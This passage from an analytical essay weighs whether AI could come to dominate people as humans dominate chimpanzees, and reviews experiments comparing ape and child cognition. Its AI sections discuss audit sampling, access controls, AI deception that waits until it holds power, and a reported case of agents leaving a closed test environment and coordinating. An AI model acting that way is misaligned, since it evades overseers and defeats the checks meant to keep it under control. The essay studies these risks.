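Still, the distinction between intelligence and power is useful, because people may be able to keep an intelligent system from becoming powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stop those capabilities from becoming power, largely by limiting what each system can access and do. Writers who fear superintelligence usually doubt this, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to give AI goals that suit people.

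*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) gives another reason why intelligence may not lead to power. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because the answer depends on experiments that take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

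*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an AI Futures Project post by Scott Alexander and colleagues who expect rapid AI progress, disputes how tight this limit is. It notes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while developers of self-driving cars needed about two decades. The roads were the same for both, so much of the difference lies in how much a learner gets out of each hour of experience. A commenter on the post suspects that people have a large head start because evolution gave them the balance and movement skills that driving and cycling use. Either way, the need for experiments puts some limit on how fast any mind can learn, but that limit is faster than the human pace.

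### One scale or many

Kelly begins his case against a single scale of intelligence with a list of eight very different animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. He argues that if intelligence were one quantity, scientists should be able to rank these animals by it, but no evidence supports any ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does most other things far worse than a person.

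Kelly expects AI to have a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He attributes this to trade-offs that affect anything engineers build, and he thinks a mind that does everything will always lose to specialists. He wrote in 2017, when most AI systems did one job. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer legal questions, which weakens this part of his case.

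Ed Felten, another Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He uses the example of centre fielders in baseball, who have to run, throw and hit. These are separate skills, but every professional centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, so he argues that it makes sense to call them better players.

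Felten's point holds for any way of combining skills. Suppose we score each mind on several abilities, weight each score by its importance, and add up the results. If one mind scores higher on every ability, it has the higher total whatever positive weights we choose. The weights can affect the ranking only when each mind is better than the other at some ability.

Humans do not meet Felten's condition with respect to chimpanzees if Russell is right about chimpanzees' short-term memory. The chimpanzee-human argument requires less than Felten's condition, only a lead in the abilities that bring control. A harder problem, raised by one of Felten's readers, is that scouts know what skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list of skills for intelligence. There is also no agreed list of the abilities that bring control, so it may be hard to tell how close an AI is to having them.

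Alexander and his colleagues answer with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017), which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train makes a combination taller than either alone. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Alexander and his colleagues argue that, in the same way, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

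The parody answers the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't show that anyone will build an AI as far ahead of people as Mozart was ahead of a tree shrew.

### AI against people who use it

Narayanan and Kapoor's more original point is that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI", because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, so a better AI also makes people more capable. They admit that humans are slow, and that this is decisive in chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few important tasks depend on that kind of speed. For those that do, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

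The claim that a person with an AI can match the AI alone is close to true by definition. The person can always hand the task to the AI, so the two together should do at least as well, provided that the person knows when to step aside and causes no delay. The important question is how much the person adds, and in chess that is almost nothing. The claim about people "acting with the help of AI" remains true there even though the person has become unnecessary. A company in that situation could remove the person and lose only a human check on the machine.

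People with AI tools include some who want to hurt others. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this kind of worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI is changing the job market slowly, but fears risks that even its developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that attackers need not wait while organizations slowly adopt new tools. Their answer to misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and they want governments to spend more on strengthening defenders.

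### Two predictions

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion, so a more intelligent machine would have little room to do better. They base this on the idea of irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance and that no forecaster can remove. For example, the best forecast for a fair coin is 50 percent, and its average squared error is always 0.25.

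The condition about self-interest matters because participants in many persuasion experiments lose nothing by being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study of language models in which some participants only reported whether they believed a claim, and others donated a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being persuaded. Neither result shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their predictions are somewhat vague, since they don't say how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as overconfidence or impatience.

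Alexander and his colleagues accept that some forecasting error is irreducible but see no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. The best person in a city of a million usually outperforms the best in a village of a hundred, and better methods improve performance further. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and websites have learned to combine many people's forecasts into better ones. Alexander and his colleagues compare putting the limit at today's best performance to measuring the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can go faster. They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since performance there may be near its maximum.

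The commenter who discussed driving replies that the improvements in these examples are getting smaller. If each generation of runners gains half as many seconds as the one before, their times keep improving but never fall below a certain limit. This is a fair reply about athletes, but AI developers can change the machine itself, and nobody knows the limits of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, complain that Alexander's response mostly misses their point. They never meant that evolution had made people nearly perfect forecasters, or that the limit on how far forecasting error can be reduced was a fixed number. Better polling lowers that limit, and better training helps people get closer to it. They think forecasting, unlike chess, needs fairly little computation, so an expert team with simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as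 the data allow.

The word "simple" matters because, according to the guide, advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team could use the strongest AI available and copy its answers, AI could never beat the team, and no result would count against the prediction. If the team has only simple tools, forecasting tournaments can settle the question, and researchers have since run them with newer systems.

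### Intelligence as a pool of resources

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the species comparison for another reason. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he argues that the word "intelligence" covers both learning and doing. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an adult for what they can already do. A person with severe amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new. Humans normally learn while they act, but AI developers usually train a system, test it and then release a version that no longer learns.

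Drexler describes AI as "a pool of resources, not a thing". One model designs proteins, another proves theorems, and a company can run millions of copies of either on the jobs it chooses. AI research is a collection of such jobs, so AI can speed it up without any one system rebuilding itself. If Drexler is right, there is no single rival whose intentions we need to worry about, so we should ask what people will do with AI.

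He grants in a footnote that powerful AI agents are possible, but considers their extra value "surprisingly small" because other arrangements can do the same work. Developers have since put great effort into agents, which suggests that they disagree. A pool of resources could also leave people dependent even if no agent aimed for that. If every ministry and bank relied on the same few models for its decisions, a flaw in those models would affect all of them at once, and few people might still know how to make those decisions themselves.

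### Checking work that one could not do

Chimpanzees could not hire humans, but people can hire an AI. They may still be unable to judge its work. Patients have a similar problem with surgeons, and they rely on licences, second opinions and courts. These work partly because surgeons can lose their careers and other surgeons can spot bad work. If only other AI systems can judge an AI's work, people must decide which AI to trust.

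Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They expect that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either that person will become a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor will win the business. So they prefer periodic audits, automatic monitoring, circuit breakers, and rules that give each system only the access it needs. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

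Audits work much better against repeated mistakes than against a single disaster. Suppose auditors examine a random 5 percent of an AI's actions. If the AI makes the same harmful mistake 100 times, the chance that they see at least one case is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. If it takes one disastrous action, the chance is 5 percent, and they may find it too late. Limits on access protect better against single disasters, but each limit also makes the AI less useful.

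Competition could weaken those limits just as it weakens human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and was the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence. They say social media turned out differently because people find it hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product. Harm from a slow loss of human control would probably be hard to trace too, unlike harm from a car crash.

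Alexander and his colleagues think this kind of control suits the early stage, when AI is near the human level. They compare a far more capable AI to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords keep out most intruders, but a spy agency must also worry that its own employees are working for someone else. In their view, access controls cannot replace making sure that the AI isn't trying to get around those controls.

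### Tools with goals

A hammer does nothing once its owner puts it down, but an AI agent chooses its own steps toward a goal someone gives it, including steps its owner never considered. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice will catch dangerous agents. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. An AI would also have to behave well in many small jobs before anyone gave it a large one.

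An AI could behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that companies are that careful. In July 2025, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company withdrew it briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions afterwards.

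The 2026 escapes from closed environments are a more direct test. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes how OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment, searched the internet for solutions to their test problems and coordinated with one another. Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts the risk that AI will wipe out humanity in the same class as an alien landing. The agents used methods nobody had permitted, which is good evidence that an agent can act outside its owner's control, but not that it wants control for itself.

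Narayanan and Kapoor also expected agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916, and criticized Google for publishing neither the code nor the full instructions. But they saw growing evidence that agents can work almost alone on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. To the extent that agents can do this, it is less safe to assume they will be ineffective.

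### What each side must show

Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that people's controls will still work on much more capable systems, not only that they work now. They have named recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, as the development most likely to prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that their framework holds "unless and until" some such break occurs, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August 2026, based on two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That is some evidence that the break has not happened, but it is little help in predicting when it might.

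They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. The chimpanzee comparison is most worrying there, because force is one of the main ways one group dominates another. Alexander and his colleagues add that armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies, so military and civilian AI are hard to separate.

People who fear AI dominance need to show how capability becomes power when people are trying to prevent it. Saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to gain power isn't enough. Stronger evidence would be cases in which careful owners who knew the danger and had good reason to keep control lost it anyway, or gave it up because a rival had done so. They also need to show that people add little to AI's performance in the tasks that matter most for control, such as strategy and security, not only in chess.

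The philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of AI's development from its speed and scale. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence, such as the decades it took factories to benefit from electricity, concerns speed. Slow adoption would give people time to build better controls but would not guarantee that they did. If companies and governments hand over a few more decisions each year because AI makes better ones, people could keep formal authority for decades while gradually losing the ability to use it.

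## What tests show about chimpanzee and human minds

Even if culture or technology made humans powerful, individual human and chimpanzee minds must differ in some way. Writers who call humans "slightly" more intelligent than chimpanzees claim that this difference is small, but premise 1, about brains and genes, does not establish that. Psychologists have tested the claim by giving apes and people the same problems.

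### Sixteen tasks for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two competing hypotheses in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans simply have more general intelligence, they should remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead, and so beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, children too young for school should beat apes at those skills but only match them at the rest. The second hypothesis is close to the view of Tomasello, who was on the team.

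The Primate Cognition Test Battery has 16 tasks. Ten concern the physical world, covering space, quantities and causes. In one of these, an experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and then swaps the cups' positions. In another, she shakes two cups, and only the one containing food rattles. The other six tasks are social, covering learning from a demonstration, communication, and theory of mind, which means working out what others see, know or intend. In one, the experimenter tries and fails to get a reward out of one of two containers, and a subject who understands what she wanted will choose that container.

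The team tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. The children had been talking for about a year. Each subject took all the tests with one human experimenter, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

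| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, average | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Social, average | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. "The human children were not more intelligent but had stronger social cognition," Herrmann said in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. People debating AI, though, use "intelligence" in a broad sense that includes learning from a demonstration.

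### What the averages hide

The tie on the physical tasks depends heavily on one trial. Each subject had a single chance to use a stick to pull in an out-of-reach reward, and 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children did better on all three of the other causal tasks. Without the stick task, the children's causality score would be 0.80 and the chimpanzees' 0.63, and their average physical scores would be 0.73 and 0.67.

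Guessing also makes some gaps look smaller than they are. In the rattling task, a subject who always guesses will be right half the time. The chimpanzees were right on 61 percent of trials and the children on 85 percent. If subjects guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the chimpanzees knew it on only 22 percent of trials and the children on 70 percent.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on tests of understanding causes, and offered a second interpretation of their results. The ability to understand causes that can't be seen, such as other people's thoughts, may distinguish humans. The researchers still think it plausible that this ability evolved first for understanding people and only later spread to objects.

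The social gap is also uneven across the tasks. About two-thirds of it comes from the social learning scale, which had only three trials. In each, the experimenter showed how to get a reward, for example by opening a plastic tube. The children usually followed her method, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube. Without this scale, the children still lead by about 0.69 to 0.49. On one of the social tasks, pointing at a cup to ask for the reward inside, the three species scored almost the same.

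Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and suggest that living with people has in some sense selected dogs for social skill. Yet nobody thinks dogs are closer than chimpanzees to inventing writing. A high score on social tasks may therefore partly reflect how readily an animal pays attention to people, which helps it learn from them but cannot be all that made humans powerful.

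The battery is also a coarse measure of cognition. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports scores for 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons, whose ancestors split from those of apes 24 to 29 million years ago. Apes have much larger brains, but the monkeys scored about as well as apes on quantities, social learning and communication. The macaques beat both ape species on theory of mind. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on space and causality, and better than the baboons only on causality. The causality difference disappeared when Schmitt and colleagues left out the stick task, which no monkey solved.

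Eighteen monkeys are a small sample, and the baboons had taken part in earlier experiments. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the social tasks may have been too hard to separate monkeys from apes, and some of the physical tasks too easy. They do not conclude that monkeys and apes have equal minds. The tie between chimpanzees and children calls for the same caution, because a test that can't separate a baboon from a chimpanzee may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child.

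Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four parrot species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. If species with very different brains keep getting similar scores, the battery is better at showing which skills a species has than at ranking species.

### Ayumu and the numerals

In one famous case, a chimpanzee appeared to beat human adults on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa studied three mothers and their young at Kyoto University. The chimpanzees learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a harder version, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places and turned into white squares after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The player had to touch the squares in the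 order of the numerals they had replaced. A person has almost no time to move their eyes around the screen in 210 milliseconds, and guessing the order would succeed once in 120 tries.

Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, got about 79 percent right when the numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, almost as many as when they were shown for longer. Nine university students got much worse as the time became shorter, and none came close to Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

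The comparison was uneven, however. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. Ayumu had also been working with numerals since he was four. Two people matched him after practising (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009, *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*). The only other chimpanzee compared with the students, Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than their average. Ayumu's record shows what a chimpanzee's brain can do, but he was exceptional, so it is poor evidence about chimpanzees in general.

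Practice may not close the gap on longer lists. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game that about 170 people played. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score. With nine numerals, however, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, about 3 percent, while Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight. The players' version was also easier than the chimpanzees', because its numerals always started at 1 and had no gaps. But half of the players completed 24 trials or fewer, so the game cannot show how well a person would do after years of practice.

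Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees have a much smaller working memory than people. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold two items, give or take one, compared with the classic figure of seven, give or take two, for a human adult. They judged chimpanzees' working memory comparable to that of children aged four or five. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* quotes the psychologist Christoph Völter as saying that chimpanzees performed similarly to seven-year-olds on a task that needed little training.

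Even the size of the human lead depends on the measure. Read and colleagues note that the figure of seven is for people using memory tricks, and that the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can attend to only four items at once. The human lead over the chimpanzee's two is therefore either three and a half times or two times. Ayumu's feat need not contradict either figure. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare it to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed picture in mind after it is out of sight, and someone might read five numerals from such a picture without being able to reason about five things at once. So Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people holds for at most a narrow kind of memory.

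### Playing the odds

Chimpanzees also did better than people in a simple competitive game. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played on linked touch screens. Each player chose left or right. The Matcher won food if the two choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed.

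Game theory can predict how often each player should choose each side if both play as well as possible, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the Matcher receives *a* for a match on the left, *b* for a match on the right, and nothing for a failure to match. If the Mismatcher chooses right with probability *q*, the Matcher receives *a*(1 − *q*) on average by choosing left and *bq* by choosing right. The Matcher can exploit any difference between these amounts, so the Mismatcher should make them equal by setting *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two matches are worth the same, *q* is 0.5. If the left match is worth three times as much as the right, *q* rises to 0.75. The Mismatcher should therefore change behaviour when the *other* player's rewards change, which most people find surprising.

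Across three versions of the game, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose the right-hand option 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time, and the chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Martin and colleagues also tested two groups of people, in Japan and in Bossou in Guinea, on the third version. The people's choices differed from the prediction by an average of 0.135, compared with 0.020 for the chimpanzees. Other experiments had found similar errors in people. The difference between the species remained when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 trials.

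"Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions" suggests that the human brain gave up some skill at tracking opponents to make room for language. It also acknowledges that the chimpanzees and humans did not play under the same conditions. The chimpanzees were mothers playing against their own young, they played for food, and they had long experience with touch screens. The analysis that traced the chimpanzees' success to faster learning left out a quarter of their sessions, in which they heavily favoured one side of the screen.

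Playing close to equilibrium is also an imperfect measure of strategic skill. At equilibrium, both buttons give a player the same average reward, so a player who drifts from the ideal mix loses nothing until the opponent notices. The people may have drifted because their opponents did not punish them for it. The result is still good evidence that chimpanzees can follow an opponent's habits closely. Martin and colleagues expect people to do better in games that reward cooperation, where they can use language.

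### Beliefs and evidence

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and his colleagues tested whether apes understand that someone can believe something false, an ability many psychologists had thought only humans had. They adapted a test for infants, who cannot explain their answers, and used it with about forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched short films while a device recorded where they looked. In one film, a man watched a person in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man went away, and the costumed figure left. When the man came back to search, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure.

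Read and colleagues write only that apes "perhaps" attribute beliefs to people, and this caution seems right. An ape might have learned that people search for things where they last saw them, without having a concept of belief. Schmitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with the battery's theory-of-mind tasks, which an animal could solve by predicting behaviour from what it sees. The apes were also tested only on where they looked, which does not show that they could use the same understanding to make a choice.

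Flam (2025), in *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, describes a 2025 study in *Science* in which chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda chose between two canisters that might contain a treat. The sanctuary was one of the two that supplied the chimpanzees for the battery. Sometimes the chimpanzees could see the food through a window, and sometimes they could only hear something move when the researchers shook the canister. The researchers then added, removed or changed the evidence and let the chimpanzees choose again. The study had five parts, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each.

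In one part, the researchers revealed that what had looked like fruit was only a picture. The chimpanzees stopped trusting that clue and used weaker ones they remembered to find the food. An animal that only followed the latest or most striking clue could not have done this. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Flam that many animals change their beliefs as they learn, but that these chimpanzees were weighing new evidence against what they remembered. She and the anthropologist Brian Hare, who had worked on the battery, both think this requires some awareness of what one does and does not know.

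The chimpanzees were volunteers whose interest varied, so those that took part may have been quicker or more patient than average. That matters little for whether a chimpanzee can reason from evidence at all, but it matters more for how well chimpanzees in general can do it. Choosing between two canisters is also a very simple problem.

### What might be missing

Chimpanzees can remember, plan against an opponent and weigh evidence, but they may lack a kind of reasoning that people have. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that animals are good at noticing relations they can see, such as one object being larger than another, but that only people reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that two identical circles are like two identical triangles because the shapes in each pair match. On their account, the same ability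 lets people make analogies and think of weight or belief as hidden causes that link very different events.

This account fits the children's lead on causal tasks, and it resembles Herrmann and colleagues' second interpretation of their results. It fits the 2025 study less well, because the chimpanzees there weighed different kinds of clues against one another. Penn and his colleagues could answer that comparing the strength of two clues about food does not require an abstract idea of evidence. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to test whether chimpanzees apply the skill in situations that look nothing like the original one.

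Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argues in *The Gap* (2013) that people differ from chimpanzees in two ways. First, they can imagine situations in great detail and put one inside another. Someone planning a walk can picture rain, then picture how a friend would react to it, and pack a second coat. Second, they have a strong drive to link their minds with others, by asking what others think and telling them what they have imagined. Either trait alone would help a little, but together they let one person use another's experience to plan.

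Apes have some foresight. Read and colleagues cite reports of apes saving tools for later use. But they think great apes cannot look at a block of stone and imagine the hand-axe someone could make from it, which is the kind of imagining Suddendorf means. Suddendorf's second difference is close to Tomasello's shared intentionality and fits the battery's social results well.

The battery cannot show which account is right, because none of its tasks required an analogy or a plan for the distant future. If Penn and his colleagues are right, one general ability sets human minds apart from chimpanzee minds, and a machine that gained a comparable ability might improve at many things at once. If Suddendorf is right, part of the human advantage comes from wanting to share thoughts, which better reasoning would not give a machine.

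Pothos and Widdows think neither account describes a difference in kind. They argue that animals have the other ingredients of human achievement, including inference and invention, and that only complex language sets people apart. The evidence on inference and memory partly supports them, but it can't settle the question, because a task simple enough for a chimpanzee to attempt may not require an ability that only people have.

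### Are the comparisons fair?

The battery's social results drew criticism within months. In a letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) pointed out that the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and were tested by a member of their own species, whereas the apes were alone and confined, heard no instructions and were tested by a member of another species. A parent might also have unintentionally given the answer away, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did when the horse seemed to do arithmetic.

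Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied equally to the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees did as well as the children. Among them, only the species of the tester could explain why the apes did worse on the social tasks in particular, and they cited one experiment that compared human and ape demonstrators and found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, so discomfort is unlikely to explain the apes' low scores.

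The reply is convincing about the parents and the confinement, but one experiment is weak evidence about the testers. De Waal and colleagues cite several studies in which apes learned skills faithfully from familiar members of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues accept that apes learn socially, and explain that children more often prefer to copy the exact method, while apes often prefer their own. So the score of 0.10 for social learning partly reflects a preference, and does not show that chimpanzees cannot learn from others. But a preference for copying may matter as much as the ability for passing on skills that nobody fully understands.

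Captivity raises another problem. Christophe Boesch, who signed that letter and has long studied wild chimpanzees, objects to treating hand-raised captive animals as typical of the species (Boesch 2020). He cites evidence that captive chimpanzees show distress and trauma. One researcher he criticizes is Povinelli, who ran a series of experiments on seven young chimpanzees that lived together in a peer group. The Ngamba Island chimpanzees are orphans too, so they grew up without the mothers they would have learned from in the wild.

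Tomasello and Call, in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, answered an earlier version of this criticism. They found no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that captive apes, especially those raised by people, have more. They also found no evidence that very young Western, middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities. This is a reasonable defence of testing captive apes, but evidence may be lacking partly because the same tests are hard to run in a forest.

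Age is harder to deal with, because the average chimpanzee in the battery was ten and every child was two and a half. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children so that school and writing would have had little influence on them. But children keep improving for more than a decade, and Read and colleagues think human working memory grows until about puberty. A two-year-old may be passing through a level of physical understanding at which chimpanzees stop. The tie at that age is much better evidence of where human development begins to pull ahead than of how far it goes.

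Testing adults would not solve the problem either, because every adult has had a lifetime of culture. To separate the effects of brain and culture, researchers would need to compare chimpanzees and people who grew up with human culture to chimpanzees and people who grew up without it. They can study wild chimpanzees, chimpanzees that grew up in human homes without learning to talk, and people who grew up with culture, but they could not ethically raise a child without it.

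Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised without human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". If they are right, a human brain without culture achieves little more than a chimpanzee's, and human culture does little for a chimpanzee. Most of the difference between an adult person and an adult chimpanzee would then come from having a human brain and human culture together. It could not be divided into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height.

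### What "small" can mean

The tests don't support the idea that people are a few points above chimpanzees on a scale of intelligence. Children and chimpanzees have equal physical scores, but the scores differ if we remove a single trial with a stick. Their social scores differ by a factor of two, but most of that gap comes from three trials. Other tasks would give other gaps, and no one can say which choice of tasks is correct. Gopnik compares intelligence to nobility, a social idea that combines things that need not go together. She thinks AI researchers commonly picture intelligence as a substance that people have in different amounts, and that this picture makes no sense in cognitive science.

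The gap between adults is also large. A person can learn algebra, and nobody has found a way to teach it to a chimpanzee. Ayumu's memory and the matching games are narrow exceptions.

A more defensible interpretation is that the difference begins with few changes. Early in life, people and chimpanzees seem to share much of their understanding of space and quantity, and chimpanzees can also track an opponent and revise a belief. Children's clearest advantage is in learning from others, and they may also be better at grasping hidden causes. If so, evolution may have needed to add only one or two abilities, whose effects grew as children used them to learn what earlier generations knew. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the tests were not sensitive enough to rule out many other differences.

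A gap that is small in this sense supports the claim that a few changes to a mind can have enormous consequences, but not the claim that a slightly higher test score will. An AI that does somewhat better than its predecessor on many tests may be no closer to such a change, while a system with nearly the same scores might have gained the one ability that matters.

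## Evidence on whether human power comes from individuals or groups

Young children learn from others better than chimpanzees do, which fits the view that culture made humans powerful. But a test with one subject and one experimenter cannot show what a group gains from this skill. Other researchers have given joint tasks to pairs of apes and pairs of children, tracked how new skills spread through whole groups, and compared large human populations with small ones.

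### Working with a partner

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, asked whether children and chimpanzees treat a joint task as something they are doing with a partner. They gave four tasks to 32 German children aged 18 or 24 months. In one, a player had to hold up a cylinder while the other player reached in from the far side for a toy. In another, two players held a small trampoline by its rim and bounced a block on it. The child's partner was an adult, who in some rounds stopped playing for 15 seconds and just looked at the child.

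Every child tried at least once to bring their partner back, for example by pointing at the opening or pushing his handle towards him. The children communicated with him in about 60 percent of the interruptions. Thirty of the 32 also tried to put a toy back after getting it out, apparently to play again.

Three young human-raised chimpanzees did similar tasks with a caretaker they knew well. They often pulled or lifted at the right moment when there was food to gain, but they had no interest in the trampoline. When the caretaker stopped, none of them tried to get her to start again. In 22 interruptions, they tried to carry on alone 11 times, gave up on the task 8 times, and waited 3 times.

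Three chimpanzees is a very small sample. If they had a one-in-eight chance of trying to bring the caretaker back at each interruption, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 22 interruptions. So they may do it occasionally, but far less often than the children. They knew how to ask for help, because in other studies the same three had taken a person's hand or handed over an object when they could not open a container. Warneken and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees wanted the food but never formed a joint goal with the caretaker.

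### Dividing the proceeds

Partners who fight over the results of their work will not work together for long. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, built devices that always gave one partner more than the other. Pairs of three-year-olds pulled ropes to bring four marbles within reach, and three rolled to one child. The children knew they would play only once, so the lucky child did not need to keep the partner happy for another round. The lucky child gave up a marble in nine of 12 pairs when the two had pulled the same rope, but in only three of 12 when each had pulled a separate one.

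In the chimpanzee version, two animals pulled in a platform and a grape fell onto a see-saw that could tip it to either of them. When both could reach the see-saw, the lucky chimpanzee never tipped the grape to its partner, and the partner took it in 63 percent of trials. When only the lucky chimpanzee could reach the see-saw, it took the grape in 98 percent of trials. In a third version, the lucky chimpanzee could not get the grape itself, but it still tipped the grape to its partner in only 17 percent of trials. Whether the two had worked together made no difference in any version.

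The comparison is inexact because the children had marbles to share and the chimpanzees had food. But hunger can't explain the result of the third version, where the lucky chimpanzee could share without giving up any food it could have eaten.

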